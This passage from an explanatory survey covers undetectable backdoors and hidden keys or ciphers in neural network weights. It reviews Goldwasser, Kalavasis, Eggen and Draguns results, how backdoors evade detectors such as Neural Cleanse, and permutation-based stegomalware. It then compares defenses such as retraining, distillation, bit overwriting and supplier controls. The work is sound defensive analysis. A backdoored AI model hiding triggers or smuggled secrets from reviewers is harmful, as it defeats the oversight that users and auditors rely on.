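Another white-box result covers ReLU networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. It depends on the difficulty of finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a large random graph. According to Eggen and colleagues, the guarantee is also weaker, because a detector's advantage over guessing shrinks toward zero more slowly than cryptographers normally require.

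### Later extensions

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method, provided that the developer obfuscates the network before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how. A developer might obfuscate a network for an honest reason, such as protecting a trade secret.

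The proof relies on one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a very strong kind of obfuscation. With it, if two programs of the same size always give the same results, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. Cryptographers have proposed ways to build it, but Kalavasis and colleagues describe their own constructions as "purely theoretical". A company could avoid the problem by refusing obfuscated models, since the proof doesn't cover ordinary ones.

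Eggen and colleagues tried to apply the idea to networks that people use. They built backdoors into two kinds of image-recognition network, ResNet18 and Vision Transformer, and tested 16 combinations of network, dataset and target. The backdoored networks put between 85% and 100% of the altered images in the category the attacker wanted. Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector, missed all 16 backdoors.

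They conjecture, but haven't proved, that nobody can reliably detect these backdoors from the weights. The conjecture assumes that the reviewer has no clean model for comparison and can't train one.

Some of Eggen and colleagues' results are less alarming than their summary of them. In one case, accuracy on normal images fell from 93% to 84%, which a customer might notice, although they call the loss of accuracy negligible. They also write that none of the defenses they tried removed the backdoor without making the model unusable, but limiting the size of the weights in one case cut the backdoor's success rate to 35%, not far above the 27% for a clean model.

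They identify a weak point in another 2026 paper, by Choudhary and colleagues, which offers a proof for already-trained image-recognition networks. The proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model with random noise added. A reviewer who expected the original weights would instead compare the backdoored model with those weights, without the noise.

| Work | Models covered | Can the reviewer see the weights? | Main assumption | Status |
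|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Any classifier | No | One-way functions exist | Proved |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Random Fourier Features | Yes | General lattice problems are hard | Proved |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Yes | Finding hidden groups in random networks is hard | Proved, with a weaker guarantee |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Networks obfuscated after training | Yes | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | Proved |
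| Eggen and colleagues | ResNet18 and Vision Transformer | Yes | The reviewer has no clean model | Conjectured |

### How far this applies to keys and ciphers

Campbell writes that recognizing a hidden cipher without knowing its design is computationally hard, but doesn't prove it. The backdoor theorems are the closest support for this claim, though the preprint doesn't cite them.

The theorems only partly support the claim that reviewers can't find cryptographic content in a model's weights. They concern a model that gives a wrong answer when the attacker chooses, and the attacker can keep the secret that triggers it. Someone who uses a model to smuggle out a key has to put the key itself in the file, in a form the recipient can extract. A proof that reviewers can't find the trigger secret therefore doesn't automatically cover a smuggled key. None of the proofs applies to an ordinary large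 language model.

The theorems rule out a general test that could certify any model as clean, because some altered models would pass it. They don't show that every backdoor or cipher is hard to find. Anyone who knows the AES network's design, for example, can easily recognize it.

Eggen and colleagues describe 2024 work by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the usual design for language models. The functions protect a backdoor that no efficient attacker can trigger by searching for it, even with access to the weights. The backdoor isn't fully undetectable, so a reviewer might still notice that something is there.

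A good key is a string of random bits. If the network doesn't use the key and the bits around it also look random, no statistical test on the file can pick it out, however much computing power the reviewer has. Comparing the file with a trusted earlier copy would still reveal the change.

### Changing the weights without finding anything

Some responses remove hidden content without first detecting it. The most thorough is to train a model from scratch, but this costs as much as the original training and requires suitable data, which few users of open-weights models have.

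Fine-tuning takes less computation but is less reliable. In Campbell's test, it stopped the cipher immediately but left the key readable. Eggen and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning will always remove a backdoor, because it eventually amounts to retraining. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved that every network has a counterpart of similar size that produces the same outputs and doesn't change under the usual training method. A user might become suspicious, though, if fine-tuning had no effect on a model.

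A company could also use distillation, which means training a new model on the old model's answers. The new model would have its own weights, so a key stored in the old model's weights wouldn't carry over. A cipher probably wouldn't either, since Gerault and colleagues report that attempts to teach networks AES from examples have failed. The new model could still learn a password that the old model repeats in its answers. Some licenses also restrict using a model's output to train another model.

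Other methods change the weights slightly. According to *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025), earlier experiments on older models found that 19 to 27 of the 32 bits in each weight could be overwritten without making the models worse. A registry could overwrite the same bits with random ones, which would destroy any key stored there. Models with 16-bit or 4-bit weights have far fewer bits that can be overwritten this way. Random overwriting also might not affect the AES network, whose weights are small whole numbers that don't need the lowest bits.

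Another option is to reorder the units in a layer along with their connections, which doesn't change what the network computes. For example, if two units output 2 and 5, and the next layer multiplies these by 3 and 1, the sum is 6 + 5 = 11. Swapping the units gives 5 + 6, which is also 11. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (2026) examines malware hidden in the order of the rows and columns of a model's weights. As far as the researchers know, no general-purpose scanner can read data hidden this way. Reordering the units should scramble the data without anyone having to find it. But if the network itself computes a cipher, reordering leaves that cipher intact.

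Gilkarov and Dubin warn that attackers can store data in ways that tolerate some damage, as MaleficNet does, and that altering a model may have unwanted side effects. They therefore consider detection necessary alongside these methods.

Goldwasser and colleagues also propose leaving the weights unchanged, adding random noise to the inputs and averaging the answers. This can stop triggers that depend on tiny changes to an input if the noise is larger than those changes, but too much noise makes the model less accurate. The method does not prevent a key from leaking, because a thief can read the weights without running the model.

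If a public model contains somebody's key, no change that a downloader makes to one copy removes the key from the others. These methods can protect a key only if the developer applies them before releasing the model.

### Controlling how a model is made and released

Developers can also make it harder to add anything to a model. They could have a separate team rebuild the release file from the approved training result and compare the hashes, much as Liu and Tsai propose for quantized copies. This would reveal a change by an insider who handled only the final file, but not a key that was already in the approved result.

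Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the trainer also prove that it ran the agreed training procedure correctly. The proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, because tampering with those alone is enough to plant the white-box backdoors. Producing such a proof takes much more work than the training. The proof also helps only when the customer has specified the training procedure, not when the customer is paying for the trainer's expertise.

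Restricting suppliers is easier to put into practice because a buyer can accept models only from developers it knows, or ban models from certain countries, without examining any weights. This reduces the number of people who could tamper with the model, but doesn't remove the risk from insiders.

| Response | Key stored in the weights | Cipher that the weights compute |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | Removes it | Removes it |
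| Brief fine-tuning | May leave it readable | Stopped Campbell's AES network |
| Overwriting the lowest bits | Removes it if it is in those bits | May leave it working |
| Reordering the weights | Can scramble it | Leaves it working |
| Rebuilding the release file | Reveals it if someone added it after approval | Reveals it if someone added it after approval |
| Restricting suppliers | Makes it less likely | Makes it less likely |

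An organization worried about its own keys can also limit who has access to both the keys and the weights of a model awaiting release. Many organizations already keep their most valuable keys in hardware security modules, devices that use a key without letting staff copy it. An employee who can't copy a key can't put it in a model by any method. The devices don't protect passwords and keys that developers leave in their code, and a model may memorize these if the code is in its training data.
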